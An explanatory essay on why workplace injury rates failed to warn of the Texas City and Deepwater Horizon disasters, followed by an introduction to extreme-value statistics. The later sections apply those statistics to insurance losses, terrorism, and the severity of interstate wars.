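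Hallowell and colleagues work through the same problem in reverse, estimating the underlying rate from the recorded count. A company with 5 recordable injuries in 1 million hours, which is about 500 people working full time for a year, would report a TRIR of 1.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 2.34, so the company can't tell whether its long-run rate is less than half of what it reported or more than double. They compare a company that had 7 injuries in 980,000 hours with one that had 24 in 6 million. The first company's reported rate is nearly twice the second's (1.4 and 0.8), but their intervals overlap heavily (0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19). Estimating a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way takes about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working full time for a year.

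Hallowell and colleagues also fitted predictive models to the ten construction companies' records. They concluded that TRIR is "96% to 98% random", meaning that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. They needed at least 100 months of data to get reasonable predictions. The 96% to 98% figure is specific to those companies and models, since the noise depends on how many hours a company works. At 20 million hours, the interval around a rate of 1.0 narrows to 0.82–1.22, which is precise enough to detect a large change.

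The changes that matter most for severe accidents may barely alter the total number of injuries. Suppose hazard B in the example doubles, perhaps because the company stops inspecting its scaffolding. Serious injuries rise from 11 to 21, while total injuries rise from 1,031 to 1,061, or 3%. At a site with the same mix of hazards and 5 injuries a year, the increase is 0.15 injuries a year. Even if the site's managers knew the old rate exactly, they would need records of about 4,500 injuries, or around 900 years of data, to distinguish a 3% rise from chance.

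## Why did low injury rates not warn of Texas City and Deepwater Horizon?

Chance affects a very large plant's injury rate less than a small site's, but the rate can still be a poor guide to the plant's worst accident. BP's refinery in Texas City, the third-largest in the United States, had a recordable injury rate one-third of the industry average before an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. These figures come from *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

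Texas City's injury rate was low even for the petrochemical industry, which itself had low rates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, had studied the industry after an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in 1989. It found that the industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual injury measures.

But the recordable rate excludes deaths, so it did not count the three workers who died at the refinery in 2004. One died in a fall, and two died from burns when they opened a pipe containing hot water and steam.

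### How managers used the rate

In July 2004, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining business that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate. By then, a burst furnace pipe had caused a fire that did $30 million in damage, and the first of the year's three deaths had occurred. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told his supervisors that safety performance in the new year "may be the best ever".

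BP also tied a small part of the refinery's bonuses to low injury rates. In the 2003–2004 bonus plan, cost targets made up 50% of the bonus and safety made up 10%, with the recordable injury rate as the only safety measure. Managers raised the site's bonuses despite the deaths in 2004.

According to the Chemical Safety Board, BP's executives in London considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved. This was probably the most damaging use of the rate. OSHA made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. From 1995 to March 2005, it did none of its most thorough planned process-safety inspections at oil refineries.

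After the Texas City explosion, BP appointed an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions, and that other companies did the same (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

Underreporting may partly explain the low rate. The refinery's own 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Still, the panel thought BP had significantly improved at preventing injuries, and even a complete injury count would have missed most of what went wrong next.

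### The explosion and the records that did warn of it

The accident began when workers restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours, they pumped flammable liquid into the 52-metre tower without letting any out. The level indicator showed the liquid falling while it was rising. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass was too dirty to use.

Liquid eventually spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight roughly tripled the pressure on the relief valves below. The valves opened for six minutes and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches emergency discharges. The drum's stack vented into the open air instead of to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. The drum overfilled, and liquid shot out of the 34-metre stack and formed a flammable cloud as it evaporated. An idling pickup truck probably ignited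 the cloud. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 37 metres from the drum.

Nobody was hurt until the vapour cloud ignited. Much of the same sequence of events had happened before, and all of it could have happened every week without changing the injury rate, as long as the vapour did not ignite.

Investigators found eight serious incidents involving this blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004. Two were fires. In the other six, a flammable cloud formed at or near ground level but didn't ignite. One of these, in February 1994, was almost the same accident. A faulty level instrument misled the operators, another tower in the same unit overfilled, and its relief valves opened. BP and Amoco, the previous owner, investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

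The true chance that a cloud would explode is unknown, and six harmless clouds are too few to rule out a high one. If each cloud had a 30% chance of exploding, all six would pass harmlessly about 12% of the time. At six clouds in 11 years, a 30% chance would mean an explosion about every six years on average.

Other records were also getting worse:

- In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid rose above the range of the level indicator. In nearly half, it stayed there for over an hour.
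- Losses of containment, meaning escapes of material from pipes and vessels across the refinery, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.
- By August 2004, Texas City had caused $136 million of losses from process accidents that year, more than 90% of the total for all of BP's refining.

The increase in losses of containment could partly reflect better recording. An earlier study of the refinery counted only a little over 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001 together, so the two counts probably used different definitions. The financial losses are harder to explain this way.

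People at the refinery also made predictions, some of which look more impressive in hindsight than they should. In the 2005 safety plan, they warned that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But 23 people had died at the site in 30 years, an average of one every 16 months, so anyone who knew that history would have predicted roughly the same. The safety manager went further that February, writing in an email that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening".

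### Personal safety and process safety

Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers slips, falls, cuts and other injuries in everyday work, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control. A process-safety failure usually starts when one of these materials escapes, and it can end in a fire, an explosion or a toxic release.

Everyday injuries and major accidents need mostly different precautions. Harnesses, gloves and seat belts prevent everyday injuries but don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. In 2004, staff at the Texas City refinery recorded 48,000 observations under a programme in which they watched each other work and pointed out unsafe behaviour. The programme may well have prevented injuries, but the observers didn't usually examine process equipment or safety systems.

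A company also saves money as soon as it skips an inspection, but the pipe may not fail for years. BP told the refinery to cut costs by 25% in 1999, and the central training staff for BP's sites in the area shrank from 28 people in 1998 to eight in 2004. Consultants who surveyed the refinery's staff shortly before the explosion found that managers took more care over individual safety than over equipment, because individual safety counted for or against them right away. The consequences of neglected equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch".

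Injury rates can therefore improve while process safety gets worse, especially if managers get credit for reducing injuries and do so by diverting attention or money that process safety needs. The two are still related. The consultants also reported that production pressure, time pressure and understaffing were the main causes of accidents at the site, and all of these can lead to cut hands as well as leaks. But shared causes evidently didn't dominate at Texas City, since the injury rate and the equipment records moved in opposite directions.

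### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The well blew out on 20 April 2010. The Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reports 11 deaths, 17 injuries and serious environmental damage.

Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. This record is less informative than Texas City's because it comes from a single crew and has no comparison group. A rig that averaged one such injury every three years would have about a 10% chance of going seven years without one, so an industry with many rigs should produce several clean records by luck.

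On the day of the blowout, the crew was preparing to leave the well temporarily sealed with cement. To test the seal, they reduced the pressure inside the well and watched for signs of oil or gas coming in. The pressure in the drill pipe rose again when it should have stayed at zero, which meant the cement was leaking. The crew attributed this reading to a harmless cause, relied on a second pipe that showed no flow, and carried on replacing heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater. Oil and gas then rushed up the well and ignited on the rig. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have closed the well in an emergency, failed to seal it.

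As at Texas City, the companies mostly measured things other than process safety. Before the blowout, BP, Transocean, their trade associations and US regulators judged offshore safety largely by injuries and deaths, according to Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* (2012), a news report on the Chemical Safety Board's preliminary findings. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) criticised BP for leaving process safety out of individual performance plans, and Transocean for giving it too little weight in bonuses.

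The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported that here too, both companies had experienced near misses with lessons for Macondo, including one in December 2009. Transocean responded that it was gratified that investigators had recognised its commitment to personal safety. The company could have had that commitment and still neglected process safety, as its critics said.

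I think Deepwater Horizon is weaker evidence against relying on injury rates than Texas City is. BP's executives used the injury rate when they decided not to intervene at the Texas City refinery. On the rig, the crucial mistake was misinterpreting a pressure reading, which the crew could have done whatever their injury record was. Better measures might have led the companies to train crews differently or audit these tests, but that connection to the accident is less direct.

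### Counting leaks instead of injuries

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop standard process-safety indicators. API first published these as Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout. The standard applies to refineries and petrochemical plants, so it would not have covered Deepwater Horizon.

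The standard has four tiers. The right-hand column below is a rough guide to where some of Texas City's records would fit.

| Tier | What companies count | Example from Texas City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Losses of containment with serious consequences, or above a large threshold quantity | The 2004 furnace fire |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences or smaller quantities | Probably some of the 607 losses of containment in 2004 |
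| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as exceeding an operating limit | Startups with liquid above the indicator's range |
| 4 | Performance of the management system, such as overdue inspections or repairs | The share of safety actions completed on time |

Tiers 1 and 2 mostly record failures that have already happened (lagging indicators), while Tiers 3 and 4 are meant to reveal weaknesses before anything escapes (leading indicators). For offshore drilling, the Chemical Safety Board suggested similar measures, including the number of well kicks (unplanned flows of fluid into a well) and how crews respond to them.

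Companies usually draw the four tiers as a pyramid with Tier 4 at the base. This pyramid is more plausible than Heinrich's because its layers all concern the same kind of accident. An excessively high liquid level can lead to a release, and a release can lead to an explosion, whereas a sprained ankle can't lead to either. But the fact that minor events can escalate doesn't show that the ratio between tiers is constant, or even that plants with more events in the lower tiers have more serious accidents.

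Texas City offers some support, because its losses of containment rose by 52% in the two years before the year of the explosion, but that is one refinery over a short period. A proper test would check whether lower-tier counts at many plants predict their Tier 1 events the following year, after adjusting for plant size, much as Yorio and Moore did for injuries in mines. Even a good result would apply mostly to ordinary Tier 1 events, which are usually far less severe than Texas City. According to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012), investigators of the Macondo blowout were also cautious, saying that robust indicators "might have revealed" many of the management failures beforehand.

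Tier 3 counts also have practical problems. BP already had a computer system for recording when equipment exceeded its operating limits, but nobody had set an upper limit for the liquid level in this tower. The dangerous startups therefore didn't count as deviations, and a Tier 3 count taken from the system would have been reassuringly low. Nobody had activated the system's reports to managers either.

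Incentives also affect safety indicators. The refinery completed 95% of its process-safety actions on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and its process safety manager said the rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Restoring the bonus would probably have raised the completion rate without necessarily making the refinery safer, because staff often ticked off tasks without doing them properly. In one hazard review, reviewers had also dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible.

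### Two disasters chosen because they happened

Texas City and Deepwater Horizon are famous partly because their injury records were so good. Few people write about plants that have low injury rates and never explode, and few are surprised when a plant with a terrible injury record explodes. We therefore can't use these two cases to estimate how often a low injury rate is misleading.

Suppose an industry has 200 plants, half with low injury rates and half with high ones, and suffers ten disasters over some period. Here are two ways the disasters could be distributed:

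| | Disasters at 100 low-rate plants | Disasters at 100 high-rate plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury rates predict disasters | 2 | 8 |
| Injury rates predict nothing | 5 | 5 |

In both rows, someone could find two disasters at plants with low injury rates. But in the first row, a plant with a low injury rate has only a quarter of the risk of a plant with a high one, and an insurer should take that difference into account. Finding out which row is correct requires data on all 200 plants.

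The disasters do refute the claim that a low injury rate proves a plant is safe, since one counterexample is enough. Even in the first row, a low-rate plant has a 2% chance of disaster, which may be far too high if the disaster could kill hundreds of people. The decision in London matters because BP's executives treated a low rate as sufficient evidence of safety when they had plenty of other evidence about the refinery.

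The warning signs raise the same selection problem. Investigators reviewed over 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews about a refinery they knew had exploded, and a search on that scale would turn up worrying documents at many plants that have not exploded. BP's internal auditors had reviewed 35 business units in 2003 and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of them. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found significant weaknesses in process-safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries. Executives could not have used signs this common to identify which site was about to have a disaster.

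Texas City did stand out on a few measures, including its share of BP's process-accident losses. In 2004, it also ranked last among 29 Gulf Coast refineries and 79th of 82 nationally for mechanical availability, the share of time that equipment is fit to run. To judge how useful that ranking was as a warning, we would need to know what happened at the other 81 refineries, including the three that ranked lower.

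## How do statisticians extrapolate beyond the largest loss on record?

Leak counts and injury rates can at best help to rank plants by risk. A company that insures a plant also has to decide how large a loss to prepare for, and that loss may be larger than any the industry has suffered. Statisticians estimate its size by fitting a curve to the largest losses on record and extending the curve beyond them. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, explains which curves to use. Engineers apply it to floods and heatwaves, and insurers to large claims. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to predict how likely language models are to produce harmful outputs in response to new queries.

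The theory is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from minor incidents, because the analyst discards most of them and fits the curve only to the losses in the tail.

### The largest of many losses

The theory began with maxima, such as the largest loss in each year. Averages of many independent quantities usually follow a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual quantities are distributed. In 1928, Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published a similar result for maxima.

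Suppose n losses are independent and come from one distribution. The largest of them tends to grow with n, so we subtract one number from it and divide by another, both of which depend on n, to keep it on a stable scale. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum M then approaches a fixed curve as n grows, the curve must have one of three forms. *Deviance Voronoi Residuals for Space-Time Point Process Models* (2024), a paper on earthquake insurance, gives them as:

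- Fréchet: P(M ≤ x) = exp(−x^(−a)), for x > 0
- Gumbel: P(M ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x))
- Weibull: P(M ≤ x) = exp(−(−x)^a), for x ≤ 0

The Fréchet form is easy to derive for the power law P(X > x) = 1/x. The chance that one loss is below nx is 1 − 1/(nx), so the chance that all n losses are below nx is (1 − 1/(nx))ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches exp(−1/x), which is the Fréchet form with a = 1. Similar calculations for an exponential distribution and a uniform one (in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely) give the other two forms:

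| Distribution of single losses | Form for the maximum | Typical largest loss when there are ten times as many losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law with a = 1 | Fréchet | Ten times as large |
| Exponential with mean 1 | Gumbel | Larger by 2.3 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Weibull | Ten times closer to 1 |

Statisticians usually combine the three forms into one family with a shape parameter, ξ (the Greek letter xi). If ξ is positive, the form is Fréchet, with ξ = 1/a, and the tail is heavy. If ξ is zero, the form is Gumbel and the tail falls exponentially. If ξ is negative, the form is Weibull and there is a largest possible value. Climate researchers fit this family to yearly maximum temperatures, as in *Changes in the distribution of observed annual maximum temperatures in Europe* (2021).

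### Losses above a threshold

Using only the largest loss of each year wastes information, because a year with three disasters contributes no more data than a year with one. The main alternative is to use every loss above a chosen threshold, u. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) reports that researchers generally believe this makes better use of the data, but argues that either method can be better, depending on the data and the question. The European temperature study used yearly maxima partly because it would have been hard to choose a good threshold for so many places.

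The mathematical basis for using a threshold is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the mid-1970s. It shows that under mild conditions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

The left-hand side is the share of losses above x among those that exceed u. The scale parameter β sets the typical size of the excess over u, in the same unit as the losses. The shape parameter ξ is the same number as in the distribution of maxima:

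- If ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law with tail exponent a = 1/ξ.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−(x − u)/β).
- If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u − β/ξ.

When β = ξu, the formula simplifies to (x/u)^(−1/ξ), a pure power law that starts at u. For other values of β with a positive ξ, the curve approaches a power law only as losses grow.

If the formula holds exactly above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a new scale of β + ξ(v − u). Statisticians rely on this property when they extrapolate. They estimate ξ from the recorded losses above u, then assume that it stays the same beyond the largest one.

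### Estimating ξ

The standard way to estimate β and ξ is maximum likelihood, which chooses the pair of values that makes the observed losses most probable. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) give the large-sample standard error of ξ as about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. They warn that the estimates can have a large bias in small samples.

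If the losses follow a power law from u upwards, a simpler method works. The Hill estimator is the average logarithm of each loss divided by the threshold:

estimated ξ = average of ln(xᵢ/u)

For example, if the threshold is $1 million and the losses are $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $10 million, the logarithms are 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. The estimate of ξ is then about 1.2, or a tail exponent of about 0.84. If the largest loss had been $100 million instead, the estimate would have been about 1.8.

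The Hill estimator has a standard error of only about ξ/√n, but it gains this precision by assuming a power law. Subtracting a fixed amount from every loss, as an insurer does when it records claims after a deductible, also changes its estimate.

### How large is the 100-year loss?

The return level is the loss that should be exceeded once in T years on average. If λ losses a year exceed u, the return level x satisfies λ × P(X > x | X > u) = 1/T. Solving for x gives:

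x = u + (β/ξ)((λT)^ξ − 1)

Suppose an insurer has recorded 50 losses above $1 million in ten years, so u is $1 million and λ is 5. It estimates β at $1 million and ξ at 0.75. For the 100-year loss, λT is 500, and the formula gives about $141 million. That is probably far larger than any loss the insurer has seen, since the 10-year loss on the same curve is about $25 million.

The standard error of ξ is about 1.75/√50, or 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from 0.265 to 1.235. Here are the return levels for the estimate and both ends of the interval, with β held fixed:

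| Return period | ξ = 0.265 | ξ = 0.75 | ξ = 1.235 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | $8 million | $25 million | $102 million |
| 100 years | $17 million | $141 million | $1.7 billion |
| 1,000 years | $33 million | $790 million | $30 billion |

The 100-year loss varies by a factor of about 100, and the 1,000-year loss by a factor of about 900. Holding β fixed somewhat exaggerates these ranges, because fits with a higher ξ tend to have a lower β. If β shifts as large-sample theory implies, the range for the 100-year loss narrows to roughly $20 million to $1.3 billion, still a factor of about 65.

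More data would improve the estimate only slowly. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 1,200 losses above $1 million, or 245 years of records at the same rate. The range for the 100-year loss would then be about $88 million to $229 million.

If the insurer assumed a pure power law and the Hill estimator also gave 0.75, the 100-year loss would be $106 million, with a range of about $29 million to $385 million. The added precision comes entirely from the assumption, and the range doesn't account for the possibility that the assumption is wrong.

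The frequency of losses affects the 100-year loss less than the shape of the tail does. If twice as many losses exceeded $1 million each year, with the same β and ξ, the 100-year loss would rise from $141 million to about $237 million. Raising ξ by one standard error instead, to 1, would increase it to $500 million. A count of incidents can at best provide λ, so even a perfect count would leave most of the uncertainty about the 100-year loss.

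If losses arrive independently at a constant rate, even a correctly estimated 100-year loss has about a 10% chance of being exceeded within ten years and a 63% chance within 100 years, so it is not the worst loss to expect in a century.

### Where does the tail begin?

I took the $1 million threshold as given, but in practice the analyst must choose it. If the threshold u is too low, ordinary losses influence the estimate of ξ, and if it is too high, too few losses remain for a reliable estimate. As the record grows, theory requires the analyst to use more losses but a smaller share of all those recorded.

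Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and applied most of them to summer rainfall in Padova, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. The data had 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm. The procedures that fitted a generalized Pareto distribution gave thresholds from about 14 mm (663 days above it) to 53 mm (34 days). Their estimates of the 100-year rainfall still largely agreed, ranging from 108 to 125 mm.

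The procedures based on the Hill estimator and similar methods gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest is clearly wrong, since about 45 days in the 139 summers had more than 48 mm of rain. The procedure that gave 348 mm used a threshold of only 16 mm, so it treated moderate rainfall as part of a power law and made the tail look much too heavy. It estimated ξ at 0.51, while the generalized Pareto fits gave 0.07 to 0.24.

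The disagreement is striking because rainfall in Padova is a fairly easy case. Its ξ is small, and 139 years of data should be enough to estimate a 100-year level with little extrapolation. In simulations, Belzile and Davison found that maximum likelihood worked less well when ξ was 0.5 or more, as in the insurance example. No procedure was best for every distribution they tried. They also doubt that a correct threshold exists in most cases, because the ordinary part of a distribution usually changes into the tail gradually.

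### Is it really a power law?

Researchers who study the sizes of cities, wars or blackouts often assume a pure power law without using extreme-value theory. The traditional evidence is a straight line on a log-log plot, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. If P(X > x) = Cx^(−a), then ln P(X > x) = ln C − a ln x, which is a straight line with slope −a.

But distributions other than power laws can look straight too. On logarithmic scales, the density of a log-normal is a parabola, and a short stretch of a wide parabola is almost a straight line. Even the sample of 100 values that Clauset and colleagues drew from an exponential distribution looked roughly straight. So a clearly curved plot is evidence against a power law, but a straight plot is only weak evidence for one.

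Drawing a line through the points is also a bad way to estimate the exponent. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a = 1.5 and fitted straight lines to histograms of them. The lines gave estimates of a between 0.2 and 0.5, with reported errors of at most 0.1. The appropriate maximum-likelihood estimates were 1.49 and 1.50.

Their own procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a power law above each possible lower cutoff, using maximum likelihood. For continuous data, this is the Hill estimator.
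2. Choose the cutoff at which the data are closest to the fitted curve. The distance is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative shares, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
3. Simulate many data sets from the fitted model, then fit a power law to each of them in the same way. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets that are further from their own fitted curve than the real data are from theirs.
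4. Compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal, by calculating which one makes the data more probable and whether the difference could be due to chance.

The hypothesis being tested here is the power law, so a small p-value is evidence against it. That can confuse people who are used to seeing small p-values as good news, because most researchers test a hypothesis they hope to reject, such as that a drug has no effect. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the power law were true, only 3% of data sets would fit it as badly as the real one does. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when the p-value is 0.1 or below.

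A large p-value means only that the test has not ruled out the power law. There may be too few data to rule it out, or a different curve may fit just as well or better. Solar flares have a p-value of 1.00 in their analysis, the maximum. Yet a power law with an exponential cutoff, which predicts fewer very large flares than the pure power law, fits the same data significantly better.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that people had suggested might follow power laws. They rejected the power law for seven, including wildfires and Californian earthquakes. Of the other 17, only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* gave convincing support, with a good fit and no plausible alternative. Only 59 of the 211 American blackouts in their data were above the cutoff, too few to rule out even an exponential distribution. They could rule out a log-normal distribution for only one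 of the 24 data sets.

When two curves fit the data about equally well, Clauset and colleagues recommend looking for other reasons to prefer one, such as a mechanism that would produce it.

The procedure is still widely used. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) applied it to cyber-insurance claims. Its weakest step is probably the choice of cutoff. In a deliberately difficult test, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to estimate the cutoff well. Belzile and Davison cite later work showing that the rule tends to set the cutoff too high and estimates the exponent less accurately than a well-chosen Hill estimator. For Padova, the rule gave a 100-year rainfall of 146 mm, higher than every estimate from generalized Pareto fits.

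### What the theorems assume

In their basic form, both theorems assume that losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. They also describe a limit, and can't be used to tell how close a particular data set is to it. For a bell curve, the correct limit is ξ = 0, but convergence is so slow that fits to real samples typically give a negative ξ. An analyst who took this literally would wrongly conclude that there is a maximum possible value.

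Losses are not independent when one cause produces several of them. Suppose the insurer's 50 losses came from ten software failures that each hit five customers. Analysts often keep only the largest loss from each cluster, which would leave the insurer with ten observations. With the same estimate of ξ, the standard error would be 0.55, and the 95% interval would run from below zero to about 1.8. That range includes both tails with a maximum possible loss and tails much heavier than any in the table of return levels.

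Statisticians can adjust for clusters, and extensions of the theory cover many kinds of dependent data. Belzile and Davison found that ignoring the dependence had little effect on the choice of threshold but caused a large bias in return levels.

A changing distribution is harder to deal with. If the changes follow a known pattern, such as the seasons, an analyst can study each season separately or let the threshold vary. Belzile and Davison used only data from July to September for this reason. But these methods require enough data from each period, and they don't help if next year's losses come from a distribution that nobody has observed, as may happen when the technology changes.

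### When the average is infinite

Losses have a finite mean only if ξ is below 1. In that case, losses above the threshold average u + β/(1 − ξ). For the insurer, this is $5 million at ξ = 0.75, so five losses a year cost $25 million on average. The expected yearly cost is about $12 million at the lower end of the interval for ξ and infinite at the upper end, so ten years of data are not enough to tell whether the insurer's expected loss is finite.

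Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that such distributions are less strange than they sound. If U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. (The chance that 1/U exceeds x is exactly 1/x, the power law with a = 1.) They collected estimates of the tail exponent from many studies, including these:

| Type of loss | Tail exponent a | Shape parameter ξ = 1/a |
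| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Some wind catastrophes | about 0.7 | about 1.4 |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | about 0.85 | about 1.2 |
| A French insurer's marine losses | about 0.9 | about 1.1 |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7–1.2 | 0.8–1.4 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6–1.5 | 0.7–1.7 |

Chen and Wang chose these examples to show that infinite-mean models are useful, so the examples are weak evidence of how common such heavy tails are. Belzile and Davison write that a ξ of even 0.5 is rare in applications. The two papers may cover different applications, since rainfall usually has a much lighter tail than financial losses. The individual estimates are also uncertain. In the bank study, six of the eight business lines had an estimated exponent below 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two.

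No real loss can be infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but they point out that capping the losses can make the answer depend heavily on the cap. For a power law with a = 0.7 that starts at $1 million, the average loss is about $24 million with a cap of $1 billion and about $208 million with a cap of $1 trillion. Hardly any losses fall between the two caps, so the record is little help in choosing one.

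An infinite mean also makes past averages misleading, however long the record. When a = 0.7, the total of all losses is on average only about 3.3 times the largest single loss, so one new disaster can change the average drastically. The usual confidence intervals for an average don't work either, because they require a finite variance.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that diversification, which normally reduces an insurer's risk, increases it when independent losses follow a Pareto distribution (a pure power law) with an infinite mean. With a = 0.7, an insurer that takes a tenth of each of ten such losses is about twice as likely to face a very large payout as one that takes all of a single loss. With a tenth share, a loss must be ten times larger to produce the same payout, but losses that large are only about five times rarer, and the insurer is exposed to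 ten losses instead of one.

Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ranking of losses when the mean loss may be infinite. Medians and return levels remain finite even then. At ξ = 1.235, for example, the insurer's 100-year loss is $1.7 billion, although its expected yearly loss is infinite. The insurer could hold enough capital for a loss of that size, but it couldn't set a premium by adding a margin to the expected loss.

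## How well has this worked for wars, terrorism and cyber losses?

Researchers have extrapolated from real records of terrorist attacks, wars and cyber incidents in much the same way as the hypothetical insurer in the last section. Their forecasts are hard to check because most concern events expected only once in decades or centuries, but some of the assumptions behind them are easier to check.

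### An attack as deadly as September 11

Clauset and Woodard's main estimates of the chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 between 1968 and 2007 ran from 11% to 35%. Their power law had a tail exponent of about 1.4, so attacks ten times as deadly were about 25 times as rare. They also tried a stretched exponential (a curve that falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law), a second database and narrower groups of attacks. This widens the range considerably:

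| Attacks used | Tail | Chance of at least one | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| All | Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| All | Power law from 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| All | Power law, estimated cutoff | 35% | 18–67% |
| Second database | Power law, estimated cutoff | 53% | 12–85% |
| Before 1998, mainly international | Power law, estimated cutoff | 48% | 31–61% |
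| Developed countries | Power law, estimated cutoff | 3% | 1–5% |
| Developed countries | Power law from 10 deaths | 23% | 4–50% |

The last two rows use the same attacks and the same kind of curve, and differ only in where the tail begins. The second database uses a broader definition of terrorism. Its second-deadliest event, a 1994 massacre in Rwanda with 1,180 deaths, isn't in the first database. The power law also failed the goodness-of-fit test on this second database, possibly because many of the death counts are round numbers such as 100 or 200.

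Clauset and Woodard asked whether September 11 was a statistical outlier, which they defined as an event with a probability below about 1%. Every row supports their conclusion that it was not. But an insurer who needed a specific probability would have to choose between 3% and 53%.

Researchers asked how likely the September 11 attack was only because it had happened, so most of these estimates are not predictions. The row for attacks before 1998 comes closest to a prediction, because an analyst could have fitted that curve three years before September 11 and concluded that such an attack was quite likely in a record of that length.

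The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, ran Clauset and Woodard's code on artificial records for which they knew the true probability. A 90% interval should contain the true probability in 90% of runs. The intervals came close to this in four of six set-ups, but contained it in only 64% and 71% of runs in the other two. The 64% set-up combined small attacks from the real database with a power law starting at ten deaths, and kept that cutoff fixed, much like the 30% estimate in the table. When the code estimated the cutoff instead, the intervals contained the true probability about as often as they should. This is a reason to prefer the wider interval of 18–67%, although the artificial records had only 1,000 attacks each and the real one has 13,274.

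Clauset and Woodard also made a forecast for 2012–2021, for three possible numbers of deadly attacks:

| Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 (the level in 2007) | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

Unlike in the insurance example, the number of attacks matters more here than the choice of tail, because the extrapolation is short. By the usual counts, no attack in that decade was as deadly as September 11. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of having no such attack was 81% with the log-normal and 54% with the power law. The outcome was therefore only 1.5 times as likely with the log-normal, which gives somebody who preferred the power law in 2012 little reason to change their mind.

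Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned whether attacks are independent and come from one distribution. A quiet decade isn't enough evidence to answer that question either.

### Is the long peace more than luck?

In the mid-20th century, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars start at random at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a fixed power law. Yet few large wars between states have started since 1945, and scholars disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real change. Clauset tested whether Richardson's model could produce such a peace by chance in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), and revisited the results in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019).

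"Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars" (Clauset, 2018) uses battle deaths to measure the severity of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. A power law with a tail exponent of 0.53 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, and a goodness-of-fit test does not reject it (p = 0.78). With that exponent, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. If the pattern continues, the chance of another war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million) is about 43% per century.

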